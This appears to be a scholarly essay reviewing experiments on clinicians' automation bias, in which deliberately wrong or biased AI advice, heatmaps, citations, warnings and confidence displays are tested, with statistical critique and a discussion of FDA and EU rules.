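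Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who Is Afraid of Black Box Algorithms?*, argue that a physician can be justified in believing the output of a system she can't see into if a reliable process produced it. They want more evidence of reliability than an accuracy figure, and accept technical checks, tests of whether results hold up under changed conditions, a history of successful use, and the judgment of people who know the field. They add that a justified belief does not by itself justify the treatment, which remains the physician's responsibility. Physicians already use laboratory tests this way. Few could explain the chemistry of a troponin test, which detects damage to heart muscle, but they know that laboratories check it constantly.

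An old objection to theories of this kind, known as the generality problem, is that any one result comes from many processes. The same recommendation is an output of "this model", of "this model used on women over 70" and of "this model used on women over 70 with a pacemaker". If the model is right 50% of the time for one patient in ten and 89% of the time for the rest, its overall accuracy is about 85%. Which of these figures describes the process depends on how narrowly one defines it. A narrower group resembles the patient more closely, but it also contains fewer people to test the model on. With 40 past patients, an observed accuracy of 50% has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points either way, so the true figure could be close to 35% or 65%. The physician in the worked example is right 70% of the time, so she should override a 35% model and probably a 65% one too. If her own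 70% also rests on 40 patients, she can't be at all sure about overriding the 65% model.

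## Experiments in which the advice was deliberately wrong

Physicians in practice rarely learn whether they were right to doubt a model, but researchers can check this in an experiment. They choose cases with an established diagnosis, attach wrong advice to some, and count how often physicians follow it. These experiments often use medical images, which are easy to show to many physicians under the same conditions.

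### Wrong suggestions about images

In the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues (2023), 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on the standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were right, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Sánchez reports that when the suggestion was right, inexperienced, moderately experienced and very experienced radiologists were all correct about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the inexperienced were correct 20% of the time, the moderately experienced 25% and the very experienced 46%.

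So beginners looked as good as experts when the suggestions were right. A hospital that tested such a system only on cases it handles well would not notice that its junior radiologists were copying. But the experiment compares right suggestions with wrong ones, and doesn't show how the radiologists would have done without any. If a beginner can rate 60% of mammograms correctly alone, the right suggestions added 20 points and the wrong ones took away 40. If she can rate only 30% correctly alone, most of the difference between the two conditions comes from the right suggestions helping her.

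In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025), nine readers searched 20 brain scans for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery that can burst. They read each scan once with the AI's marks and once without. Some marks were false alarms on harmless anatomy, such as a funnel-shaped widening where a small artery branches off. The least experienced readers rated the scans with false alarms as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the marks, but in only seven with them. The count fell from 18 to 14 for the moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for the very experienced.

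The wrong marks clearly caused the harm here, because the same people had read the same scans without them. The result for the experts is less certain, since each group had only three readers. It is also better than the result for the experts in the mammography experiment, possibly because a mark on an artery shows the reader exactly where to look, while a rating of a whole mammogram does not. A beginner can look at the marked spot too, but that helps only if she knows such a funnel is harmless.

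### Errors in a chatbot's written advice

In the summer of 2025, Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues ran a randomised trial in Pakistan in which they inserted deliberate errors into diagnostic advice from ChatGPT-4o (*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*). Forty-four physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. They could choose to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations alongside their usual references. For half of the physicians, the recommendations contained these errors in three of the six cases.

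Three physicians graded the answers on the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and the proposed next steps. According to the trial's protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, the graders did not know who had received flawed advice. The group with sound advice scored 84.9% on average, and the group with flawed advice scored 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8 to 20). The participating physicians' first choice of diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with sound advice and 76.1% with flawed advice.

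If the adjusted drop came entirely from the three cases with errors, it was about 28 points in those cases. The effect on physicians who read the errors may have been even larger, because only about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician. The trial can't show whether the training helped, since everyone had it. No group worked without ChatGPT, so the overall 14-point drop again combines the harm of wrong advice with the loss of right advice.

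### Whether it matters that the advice comes from an AI

In a reply to this trial, Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu (2026) object that any wrong information produces such effects. Physicians would presumably also make more mistakes after reading the same false statement in a textbook, but the trial had no group that read it there. An experiment can show automation bias in particular only if it gives some physicians the same wrong advice from a person.

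In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) showed eight chest X-rays to 138 radiologists and to 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine, who had less expertise in reading them. Each X-ray came with a short patient history and a proposed diagnosis, and two of the eight diagnoses were deliberately wrong. Human experts wrote all the advice, but some participants were told it came from a model called "CHEST-AI" and the others that it came from a radiologist, Dr. S. Johnson. Both were described as on a par with experts.

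The physicians' accuracy depended heavily on whether the advice was right, but did not differ significantly between advice from CHEST-AI and advice from Dr. Johnson. Among the radiologists, 28% accepted both wrong diagnoses, 28% rejected both, and the rest rejected one, so they caught about half of the errors overall. The other physicians caught about 38%. The researchers counted any disagreement with a wrong diagnosis as correct, even if the physician's alternative was also wrong, so these figures are a better measure of error detection than of diagnostic accuracy.

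Radiologists rated the advice about half a point lower on a seven-point scale when they thought it came from an AI, but they followed it about as often. So asking a hospital's radiologists whether they trust a system may be a poor way to learn how they will use it.

Gaube and colleagues call the physicians who accepted both errors "susceptible" and note that some of them did well overall. But two errors per person are too few to show that some physicians are more susceptible than others. If every radiologist had an even chance of catching each error, about 25% would catch neither and 25% would catch both, which is close to what happened. A hospital would need to test each physician on many more errors to identify the susceptible ones.

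The experiment supports Zwaan and colleagues on the narrow point. Physicians followed wrong advice, and labeling it as AI did not noticeably increase its influence, although the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a moderate difference. But being ordinary misinformation does not make the errors easier to catch. A model also differs from a colleague in ways that the experiment held constant. Gaube and colleagues point out that physicians usually ask a colleague after looking at the case themselves, whereas software may show its answer first. A model may repeat the same mistake at every hospital that uses it, while a colleague's blind spot affects only the patients she is asked about.

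Wrong advice was especially damaging on two X-rays where the disease lay behind the heart or at the top of the lungs, places where readers often miss it even without advice. This is the problem of overlapping errors from the worked example, and it can arise whoever gives the advice.

### Physicians who kept their own answer

Not every experiment found that physicians followed wrong advice so readily. In 2023, Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, had 223 dermatologists in Germany judge 24 skin lesions. For each one, the dermatologist moved a slider between "definitely benign" and "definitely malignant", then saw where a simulated AI placed the lesion, and could move her slider again. The researchers had told her that the AI was about 80% accurate, and it was wrong about five of the 24.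 The numbers of judgments were as follows:

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| First answer right, kept | 2,847 | 487 |
| First answer right, given up | 6 | 82 |
| First answer wrong, corrected | 139 | 3 |
| First answer wrong, still wrong | 1,245 | 543 |

When dermatologists were initially right and the AI was wrong, they kept the right answer in 487 of 569 cases (86%, called relative self-reliance). When they were initially wrong and the AI was right, they switched to the right answer in only 139 of 1,384 cases (10%, called relative AI reliance). Their average accuracy rose by about one percentage point, although copying the AI every time would have made them correct on 79% of the lesions instead of 65%.

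The dermatologists kept their right answer in 86% of the disagreements where the AI was wrong, but they would have kept it in 100% by ignoring the AI, so the figure doesn't show that they could detect its errors. If they had been good at detection, they would have given way more often when the AI was right than when it was wrong. They gave up a right answer in 14% of the disagreements where they could, and corrected a wrong one in only 10%, so they mostly kept their answers whether the advice was right or wrong. The difference between these rates may come partly from the scoring, which counted any answer near the middle of the slider as wrong, so a small loss of confidence could turn a right answer into a wrong one. When Küper and colleagues measured how far the slider moved towards the advice, it moved only very slightly further for right advice than for wrong.

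Their answers also show how easily a study can overcount automation bias. After wrong advice, the dermatologists' final answers were wrong in 625 cases, but in 543 of these they had already been wrong before they saw the advice. They changed a right answer to a wrong one in only the other 82. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026), a simulation with trainee doctors in breast imaging, counted a response as automation bias whenever it matched the AI's wrong suggestion. Under that rule, a trainee who would have made the same mistake alone counts as biased. Zwaan and colleagues' objection is strongest against results like these, where the advice may not have changed the answer.

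The lesions with wrong AI advice were harder for the dermatologists, whose first answers were right for 51% of these and 67% of the others. Küper and colleagues had picked the five wrong cases at random, so this overlap was accidental, but it could be larger in a real system.

Physicians did much better in a simulated intensive-care unit. Thirty-eight intensive-care physicians each saw six patients, represented by a mannequin, with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. For each patient, they did an examination, read the charts, and chose hourly doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure. They then saw doses presented as an AI's recommendations, which the researchers had invented. In two of the six cases, the recommended doses were unsafe because they were far too high or too low. The researchers asked the physicians whether they would stop each recommendation if a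 machine were about to carry it out. The physicians said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations, and would either stop or seek a second opinion on 92% of them. They also said they would stop 29% of the safe ones.

Each physician saw two cases with an unsafe recommendation. In one of them, a researcher playing the bedside nurse tried up to three times to change the physician's mind. This failed in 36 of 38 cases. In the other two, junior physicians who had meant to stop the unsafe recommendation agreed to let it through.

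This is the most encouraging result among these experiments, and the design helps to explain it. The physicians had already chosen their own dose, so an extreme recommendation stood out. The researchers had also told them that nobody had yet tested the system on new patients. Eye tracking showed that physicians looked longer at the AI's screen when its advice was unsafe, but did not spend significantly more time on its explanation or on the patient's charts. They seem to have recognised the error from the recommended dose itself. They would not catch a smaller error this way, because physicians' own doses for the same patient varied so widely that a moderately wrong recommendation would look like something a colleague might have ordered.

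In these two experiments the physicians gave their own answer before they saw the AI's, whereas in Gaube and colleagues' experiment the advice was on the screen from the start. The order may well matter, since it is easier to notice a disagreement after committing to an answer. But the tasks, the physicians and the kinds of error also differed, so we can't tell whether it does by comparing these experiments.

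### Learning from what happens to patients

In the experiments so far, a careful reader could in principle find the error in the case itself. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether physicians can detect an error from their patients' outcomes. Physicians imagined treating a fictitious rare disease with a drug still under development. An AI had supposedly classified each patient's sensitivity to the drug as high or low. Each physician saw 60 patients one after another, 30 with each label, and knew nothing about them except the label. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient recovered.

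The labels had no connection with how patients responded. In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. At the end, the physician rated the drug's effectiveness for each kind of patient from 0 to 100. The right answer was 50 for both, the difference between the two recovery rates.

The 105 physicians in the analysis had an average of 13 years of experience. They gave the drug to 89% of the patients labelled "high" and 56% of those labelled "low". They rated its effectiveness at 69.5 for the "high" patients and 51 for the "low" ones. The rating for the "low" patients was almost exactly right, but they overrated the drug for the "high" patients. They had very little evidence to correct this, because the average physician left only about three "high" patients untreated. The rating of 69.5 is close to the 70% of treated patients who recover, so a physician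 might have arrived at it by forgetting to subtract those who would have recovered without the drug.

The physicians' trust in the label also hid some of the evidence against it. At the recovery rates the researchers set, the average physician would treat 27 "high" patients, of whom about 19 recover, and leave three untreated, of whom perhaps one recovers. She would treat 17 "low" patients, of whom about 12 recover, and leave 13 untreated, of whom about three recover. About 65% of her "high" patients and 48% of her "low" ones would therefore recover. The whole gap comes from her decision to withhold the drug from more "low" patients, but it looks as if the AI has picked out the patients who do better. To see this, she has to compare only the treated patients, about 70% of whom recover in each group.

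The more she trusts the label, the fewer such comparisons she can make. A physician who treats every "high" patient and no "low" one would see about 21 of 30 recover in the first group and six of 30 in the second. These results would seem to strongly support the AI, and she would have no treated "low" patients who could prove it wrong. If she treated three of them and two recovered, she would still learn almost nothing. Following the label also harms patients. If the average physician had ignored it and treated everyone, about 21 of her "low" patients would have recovered instead of 14 or 15.

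Vinas and colleagues conclude that physicians struggled to learn from the evidence, but each physician had weaker evidence than this suggests. With 27 treated patients in one group and 17 in the other, even a physician who kept perfect records could estimate the difference in recovery rates only to within about 28 percentage points either way, so she could not rule out that the drug worked 20 points better for "high" patients. Chance would favour the "high" group for some physicians and the "low" group for others, which should roughly cancel out across all 105. The average ratings were still 18.5 points apart, so the physicians were probably giving weight to the label itself or to a misleading comparison like the one above.

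In the second experiment the drug was useless. Seventy per cent of patients recovered whether or not they took it, so the correct effectiveness rating was zero. The 118 physicians gave the drug to 78% of the "high" patients and 37% of the "low" ones, and rated its effectiveness at 67.6 for the "high" patients and 47.2 for the "low" ones.

Here, withholding the drug can't make the "low" patients do worse, because about 21 of the 30 patients in each group recover whatever the physician does. But the average physician sees about 16 "high" patients take the drug and recover, compared with about eight "low" patients. If she judges the drug by these successes, she will think it works, and works better for the "high" group. Psychologists call this an illusion of causality, and it is strongest when most patients would recover anyway.

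This mistake is harder to attribute to the small number of patients. A physician who kept a tally would have found that about 24 of 35 treated patients and 18 of 25 untreated patients recovered. With so few patients, chance could hide a modest benefit, but not one of 68 points. However, the physicians had to keep the tally in their heads, and they may have assumed from the start that a drug must work for somebody if an AI was selecting patients for it.

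Physicians who treated more of the "low" patients also rated the drug as more effective for them, with a correlation of 0.40 in the first experiment and 0.57 in the second. This could be because treating fewer patients lowers the rating, or because physicians who already think the drug works for "low" patients treat more of them. Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that their design doesn't establish cause. In the first experiment, physicians also reported their attitude to AI and how reliable they had found this one. Neither answer predicted how strongly the label affected their treatment decisions.

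The experiments have no group that received the same labels from a human expert. In an earlier version, from 2025, the same researchers gave ordinary internet users misleading labels without saying the labels came from an AI, and found the same pattern. So Zwaan and colleagues' objection may apply here too, and any official-looking classification might have the same effect. Vinas and colleagues also grant that they can't fully separate bias from sensible deference. The physicians knew nothing about the disease and hadn't been told whether the AI had been tested. In practice, physicians are often right to follow an established classification unless they have a strong reason not to.

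*Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026) reports a pilot study in which 59 nurses and nine physicians accepted half of the wrong recommendations they saw, despite feedback after each case. Each participant judged 21 short written cases with a recommendation from a language model, and 11 of the recommendations were deliberately wrong. After each case, participants learned whether the recommendation had been right, and gained or lost points accordingly. They accepted 374 of 748 wrong recommendations, but the true share may be slightly higher because the researchers counted 50 missing answers as rejections.

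Before they learned the answer, participants trusted the wrong recommendations less than the correct ones, by about 0.8 of a point on a seven-point scale. Many evidently had some doubt and accepted the wrong recommendations anyway. Their trust in the AI also fell as the cases went on, but only by about half a point, and only in one of the two sets. The study included few physicians, so it is weak evidence about how physicians in particular would respond. It does suggest that repeatedly learning of an AI's mistakes doesn't by itself make people good at spotting the next one. Knowing that about half the recommendations are wrong gives a nurse a reason to check each one, but not the medical knowledge needed to do so.

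### How far these results apply to practice

The advice in these experiments was wrong far more often than a hospital would knowingly accept. The share of wrong advice was 21% in Küper and colleagues' experiment, 25% in Gaube and colleagues', 30% in the mammography experiment, a third in the simulated intensive-care unit and half in the trial with ChatGPT. Researchers need many errors because each physician sees only a few cases, but people probably look harder for errors when they have just seen several. If so, physicians could detect a smaller share of errors in practice than in these experiments.

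A given level of detection is also less useful when wrong advice is rare. Choudhury and colleagues' participants rejected 50% of the wrong recommendations and 16% of the right ones. If clinicians rejected advice at these rates from a model that was wrong 5% of the time, then out of 1,000 recommendations they would reject 25 of the 50 wrong ones and about 156 of the 950 right ones. About six in seven of their rejections would be mistakes.

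Following wrong advice is also not always a failure of judgment. Gaube and colleagues told their participants that the source of the advice performed as well as experts. For an emergency physician who knows that she reads X-rays less well than a radiologist, it may be reasonable to defer to such a source when she can't see why it would be wrong. She will then accept some errors, as the physician in the worked example does when she always defers. If an experiment reports only the cases in which the advice was wrong, her deference looks like carelessness.

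Most of the participants had no patient to examine, so they had none of the private information that physicians often use to catch mistakes. One of the harder X-rays in Gaube and colleagues' experiment showed a broken rib, which a physician at the bedside might have found by pressing on the patient's chest. The participants had few interruptions and no ward full of other patients waiting, but they also had less reason to be careful, because a mistake harmed nobody. Gaube and colleagues told participants to expect eight cases to take 10 to 15 minutes, and rewarded them with entry in a raffle.

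Most of the wrong advice concerned single cases, and someone with enough skill and time could have checked it. An exception is a JAMA study of systematically biased models with heatmaps, described in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*. If physicians miss half the errors visible on an X-ray, they are unlikely to do better with a warning they can't check, like the Swedish ECG model's. But the experiments don't measure this directly, because no one asked physicians to judge a wrong warning of that kind.

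To get such a warning, the physician would have to rely on outcomes, as in Vinas and colleagues' experiments. Participants there learned every outcome within seconds, including those of patients they had left untreated. Physicians in practice can rarely learn outcomes so quickly or completely.

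## Experiments on explanations, citations and warnings

Physicians often follow wrong advice when they see only the advice, so developers and regulators have looked for information to show with it. US law relies heavily on explanations. In 2016 Congress exempted software that advises clinicians from regulation as a medical device if it meets four criteria. The fourth is that the maker must intend the software to let clinicians independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they rely mainly on their own judgment.

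The FDA, which regulates drugs and devices in the US, explains how it interprets these criteria in its latest guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). For the fourth, it recommends that the maker name the patients the software is meant for, list the data it uses, and describe in plain language how it was built and tested. Clinicians should be able to judge whether the test patients resembled their own, and whether the software is untested or unreliable for some groups. The software should also point out missing or unexpected data for each patient. This could help a physician catch some errors, such as a heart disease risk score calculated from a weight of 700 kilograms, which she could then disregard.

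The agency does not expect clinicians to have time to review the basis of the advice in an emergency, so software for urgent decisions fails the fourth criterion. Software that analyses an X-ray or an ECG remains a medical device no matter how good its explanations are, so the exemption would not cover the Swedish ECG model. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act also depends on human oversight of high-risk systems, but Vicente and Matute (2026) point out in *Warning people about the risk of AI error* that the legislation does not define adequate supervision.

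The FDA adds that developers may sometimes need to test whether clinicians can use the information. But its recommendations for this criterion do not include evidence that clinicians reject wrong advice after reviewing its basis. Several experiments have tested whether they do, and the results are mostly discouraging.

### Heatmaps from a biased model

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested a common kind of explanation in a randomised study published in JAMA in December 2023. Between April 2022 and January 2023, 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states read about patients with acute respiratory failure. For each patient, they saw the symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and a chest X-ray, then judged how likely each of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (a lasting obstruction of the airways) was to be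 a cause.

Each clinician was to see nine patients. According to The Hospitalist, the first two came without AI, the next six came with a model's predictions, and the last came with advice from a hypothetical colleague. Three of the six predictions came from a standard model and three from systematically biased ones. With each prediction, about half of the clinicians also saw a heatmap, a coloured overlay marking the parts of the X-ray that most influenced the model.

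The researchers created the bias by training models to use a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data without reflecting the patient's disease. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* gives the example of a model that rated pneumonia as highly likely if the patient was 80 or older. Age is partly visible on an X-ray, because old people's bones tend to be less dense, and the heatmaps for this model marked areas of low bone density. The clinicians' accuracy was as follows:

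| | Accuracy | Change from no model, in percentage points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| No model | 73.0% | |
| Standard model | 75.9% | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) |
| Standard model with heatmap | 77.4% | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased model | 61.7% | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) |
| Biased model with heatmap | 63.9% | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

The heatmaps could have helped most when the model was biased, but they recovered only about two of the 11 points of accuracy that clinicians lost. The confidence interval for this benefit runs from −2.7 to 7.2 points, so the heatmaps may have had no effect. Even at the top of that range, clinicians would have remained about four points less accurate than without the model. All the clinicians saw the patients without AI first, so practice or fatigue may have affected comparisons with that baseline. The comparison between clinicians with and without heatmaps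 is more reliable, because the researchers assigned the heatmaps at random.

Jabbour attributes the failure to clinicians having to understand both the explanation and what it is communicating. To detect the bias from a bright patch over the bones, a clinician must know that the patch marks what influenced the model, notice that it is in the wrong place for pneumonia, and conclude that the model is responding to something else. The heatmap shows a location but not which feature there mattered, so a patch over a rib could refer to the density of the bone, a fracture, or the lung behind it. In an example from the University of Michigan, some clinicians wrongly diagnosed pneumonia even though the marks were clearly outside the lungs.

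The clinicians also had little chance to notice a pattern. Each saw at most three patients with biased predictions, and three high ratings for pneumonia in people over 80 would hardly look strange, since pneumonia is common at that age.

A clinician who notices the bias and rejects the model's rating still has to make the diagnosis herself, because an 85-year-old patient may well have pneumonia even if the model rated it likely for a bad reason. If every clinician had understood the heatmaps perfectly, we should expect their accuracy to return to about 73%, the level they achieved without a model.

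Specialists don't seem to gain much more from heatmaps. The systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* finds that clinicians generally rate heatmaps and similar overlays well in questionnaires, but that more rigorous experiments give less favourable results. In one of these experiments, 35 neurosurgeons were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with an AI's prediction and 88.5% with the prediction and a heatmap. Of the decisions they changed because of the heatmap, 31% changed for the worse. If every such change turned a wrong answer into a right one or the reverse, the 0.8-point gain means that the heatmaps changed only about two answers in 100.

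### Citations that seem to support the answer

A language model can instead show the physician the passages its answer is based on, which are easier to interpret than a coloured patch. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a system called CORA. CORA searches dermatology guidelines and a textbook and passes the most relevant extracts to a language model, which answers from them and lists the ones it used. In the experiment with physicians, the language model was Llama-4 Scout, which a clinic can run on its own computers.

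Forty-six physicians in dermatology, from 21 countries, each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, for a total of 736 decisions. For each question, they first answered alone. They then saw CORA's answer and the passages it cited, judged whether each passage contained enough information to support that answer, and kept or changed their own. The researchers told the physicians to judge the passages whether or not they thought CORA was right. They also hid the titles of the guidelines and the textbook so that a respected name would not influence the ratings.

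Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones, and only one of the 46 did worse with CORA than without it. They were much more willing to change their minds than the dermatologists in Küper and colleagues' experiment. When they had first been wrong and the AI was right, they adopted its advice in 64% of cases, compared with only 10% for the dermatologists. But they also kept only 65% of their right answers when the AI was wrong, while the dermatologists kept 86%.

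How physicians responded depended heavily on whether they thought that at least one passage supported CORA's answer:

| | Physician first wrong, CORA right: switched to CORA's answer | Physician first right, CORA wrong: kept her answer |
|---|---|---|
| A passage seemed supportive | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 8 of 23 (34.8%) |
| No passage seemed supportive | 17 of 50 (34.0%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

Physicians gave up a right answer in 15 of 23 cases when a passage seemed to support a wrong one, but in only two of 25 when no passage did.

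This contrast is the study's most worrying result, but it is based on only 48 decisions. The 34.8% comes from 23 of them, so a single decision changes it by more than four percentage points, and its confidence interval runs from about 17% to 53%. Chance alone is unlikely to have produced so large a gap, but the true gap could be quite a bit larger or smaller.

No one assigned the support at random, either. The physician judged the passages herself after seeing CORA's answer. If she was unsure of her first answer, she may have been more likely both to find a passage convincing and to switch. Or she may have decided to switch and then rated the passage generously. The questions where a wrong answer seemed well supported may also have been harder. To find out whether the passages caused the switching, researchers would have to attach supportive, merely relevant and contradictory passages to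 right and wrong answers, as Chanda and colleagues recommend. They cite an experiment in which even randomly chosen citations raised people's trust in a language model's answers, but the participants were not experts and reported their trust without making medical decisions.

A passage on the right subject can easily seem to support a wrong answer. Suppose a question asks which drug to try first for a skin disease, and a passage says that the drug CORA chose works well. The passage may be accurate, but it does not show that this drug should come first. On the 192 questions that three physicians rated, they judged only about 61% of the cited passages supportive.

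Physicians who were persuaded were not necessarily foolish, however. The table covers 219 decisions in which either the physician's first answer or CORA's was right, but not both. In the 144 where a passage seemed supportive, CORA was right 121 times, or 84%. Accepting CORA's answer in all of them would have been a good policy overall, despite 23 errors. Fok and Weld distinguish between judging reliance by its outcome and judging it by the strategy behind it. The 15 physicians' decisions to give up a right answer were mistakes by outcome but defensible as strategy, although the physicians could not have known this, because they had no figures on CORA's accuracy.

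The lack of a supportive passage, however, was a weaker reason to reject CORA's answer than it must have seemed. CORA was still right in 50 of the 75 disagreements without one. The physicians kept their own answers in most of the 75, and 23 of those answers were right and 33 wrong. By the earlier arithmetic, a cue would have to be about 3.6 times as common when CORA was wrong as when it was right to justify overriding it, and unsupportive passages were only 1.8 times as common.

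The physicians were right in 141 of the 219 decisions. They would have been right in 146 if they had followed CORA whenever a passage seemed supportive and otherwise kept their own answers, and in 171 if they had always followed CORA. These were examination-style questions with no patient present, so the physicians had no private information that might have favoured their own answers.

The study had no group that saw CORA's answers without citations, and no group that reconsidered each question without help. Some of the rise in accuracy may therefore have come from reconsidering the questions, and there is no way to tell how much came from the passages.

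### Reviewing the basis and checking the answer

Fok and Weld consider an explanation useful if it lets a person verify the answer. They apply this standard to two explanations that both consist of highlighted text. In the first, a program is asked where Einstein was born, answers "Ulm", and highlights the sentence in a trusted source that gives his birthplace, so the reader can check the answer at a glance. In the second, a program wrongly classifies a film review as positive and highlights the sentences that praise the special effects, but the reviewer goes on to call the film terrible. Fok and Weld call this kind of explanation plausible but wrong.

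Whether CORA's passages help a physician check its answer may depend on the question. A guideline that states a drug's maximum dose can settle a question about that dose. A passage describing one disease is much less help in deciding which of five diseases best fits a patient, because the other four may fit too. Fok and Weld make a similar point with a maze that has three exits. If a program is asked which exit is nearest and draws a path to one of them, a person can check that the path reaches the exit but not that the exit is the nearest. They predict that people would do better if the program drew the shortest path to each exit. By the same reasoning, a physician choosing between treatments would need to see the evidence for the treatments that the model rejected. Nobody has yet tried this with CORA.

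If a model marks a hairline fracture on an X-ray, the mark is almost enough for a radiologist to tell whether the fracture is real. Even a vague heatmap that covers a third of the image leaves her less to search. But if the model reports no fracture, it has nothing to mark, and she has to read the whole X-ray to check whether it missed one. She can therefore check a false alarm much more easily than a missed fracture.

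With a risk score, the physician can confirm only the inputs. Suppose a model gives a man a 12% risk of a heart attack in the next ten years and lists his age, smoking and blood pressure as the main reasons. These reasons would look just as sensible beside a score of 6% or 24%.

One of the FDA's examples is similar software that predicts future heart problems from a patient's weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. The agency does not intend to regulate it as a device if it meets the other criteria, including the one on independent review. If the same software predicted a heart problem within 24 hours, the agency would regulate it. A physician can review everything the agency recommends and still not know whether the score is right. She may usefully discover that the patient's weight was recorded incorrectly, or that the developers tested the software on very few people like her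 patient. But the review will probably not reveal that the model gives the wrong importance to correct inputs.

An explanation can also help by exposing a bad reason, even if it doesn't verify the answer. Fok and Weld accept this and give the example of a model that diagnoses lung cancer but highlights something outside the lung. They think such cases are too rare to help much. Jabbour and colleagues' experiment suggests that exposing a bad reason may not be enough, because the heatmaps did so and clinicians still did not clearly benefit.

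### Warnings

If physicians can't check the advice itself, a hospital might at least warn them that it could be wrong. Vicente and Matute tested warnings in three experiments about an invented disease. In the first experiment, 175 university students imagined that they were clinicians and classified tissue samples by whether dark or light cells were more common. They classified 60 samples with advice from a simulated AI whose errors all went in the same direction, then another 25 without it. Beforehand, some students read that the AI was wrong 20% of the time, some read that it was right 80% of the time, and the rest read nothing about its accuracy.

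The two statements give the same information, but the one about errors did more to stop students from following wrong suggestions. It also did more to stop them from picking up the AI's bias and repeating its errors when they worked alone. This effect may not be general, however. Vicente and Matute cite earlier work by Kim and Song, who compared the same two descriptions in a non-medical task and found no difference.

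In the second experiment, a general warning that AI systems can be mistaken and biased also made participants less likely to acquire the bias. The third experiment added a group that worked without AI. The warning again gave some protection, but participants who had the AI's help still made more errors than those without it.

People could do the task well without help, since they only had to see which colour was more common. A warning that made them trust their own judgement therefore did little harm. A similar warning could make a physician's decisions worse if she is less accurate than the model. In the worked example, she and the model disagree about 360 patients, and the model is right about 255 of them. If a general warning leads her to override an extra tenth of these recommendations at random, she corrects about ten errors and rejects about 25 correct recommendations.

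A warning about a particular kind of patient, such as people with pacemakers, is more promising than a general one, because the physician can then rely on her own judgment for those patients alone. The FDA recommends that makers disclose the groups for which their software is untested or unreliable. These disclosures could provide such warnings, but only for groups that the maker has thought to examine.

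There is less evidence from physicians, and it is less direct. Everyone in the simulated intensive-care unit heard beforehand that the system was untested on new patients, and everyone in the Pakistan trial had training in evaluating a language model's output, so neither experiment shows how much such preparation helps.

### Displayed confidence

Many models can also give a confidence level with each answer, which amounts to a separate warning for each patient. In the best case, this would be very useful. Suppose the model in the worked example gives high confidence for 800 of the 1,000 patients and is right about 750 of them, and gives low confidence for the other 200 and is right about 100 of them. A physician who follows the model when its confidence is high, and otherwise decides for herself with her usual 70% accuracy, gets 890 patients right, compared with 850 if she follows it every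 time.

This works only if the model is less confident where it is less accurate. A model that has learned from one hospital's X-rays may be just as confident about another hospital's but right much less often. Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, used a model that had done well on X-rays from the collection used to develop it but was right on only 12 of 21 examinations from an Australian hospital, little better than guessing.

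Forty qualified radiographers and 54 students took part in 2021. Radiographers specialise in taking medical images and are not physicians. Each participant was asked to judge three examinations of an arm or a hand, first alone, then with a heatmap, and then with the AI's diagnosis and its confidence as a percentage. The feedback generally made them more accurate, but not when the AI was wrong, and it did not help students with examinations that showed an abnormality. Because the percentage came with a diagnosis, the experiment can't show whether the percentage itself helped anyone recognise an error.

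The evidence for displaying the AI's confidence is better outside medicine. In some of the experiments that Fok and Weld reviewed, on tasks such as classifying the sentiment of reviews and answering logic questions, people working with an AI outperformed both the AI alone and people alone. They did so whether they saw explanations or only the recommendation and the AI's confidence, so the explanations may have added nothing.

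### Recording one's own answer first

People who see a recommendation and its explanation before forming a view may anchor on it, keeping their own answer too close to it. A hospital can try to prevent this by requiring physicians to record their answer before the software shows its own. Fok and Weld discuss a wider family of such measures, called cognitive forcing, which make people think before they accept advice. They note that these measures take time and effort, and some users dislike them.

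Recording an answer before seeing the AI's is not enough to stop physicians from giving up right answers. The physicians who used CORA recorded an answer first for every question, and still gave up 17 of the 48 right answers that CORA contradicted. The dermatologists in Küper and colleagues' experiment also answered first but gave up a much smaller share of theirs, so the result must depend heavily on the task and on how the advice is presented. Neither experiment had a comparison group that saw the AI's answer from the start.

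The practice also gives the hospital both the physician's first answer and the model's, so it can later check which was right when they differed, and which of the physician's mistakes came from following the model.

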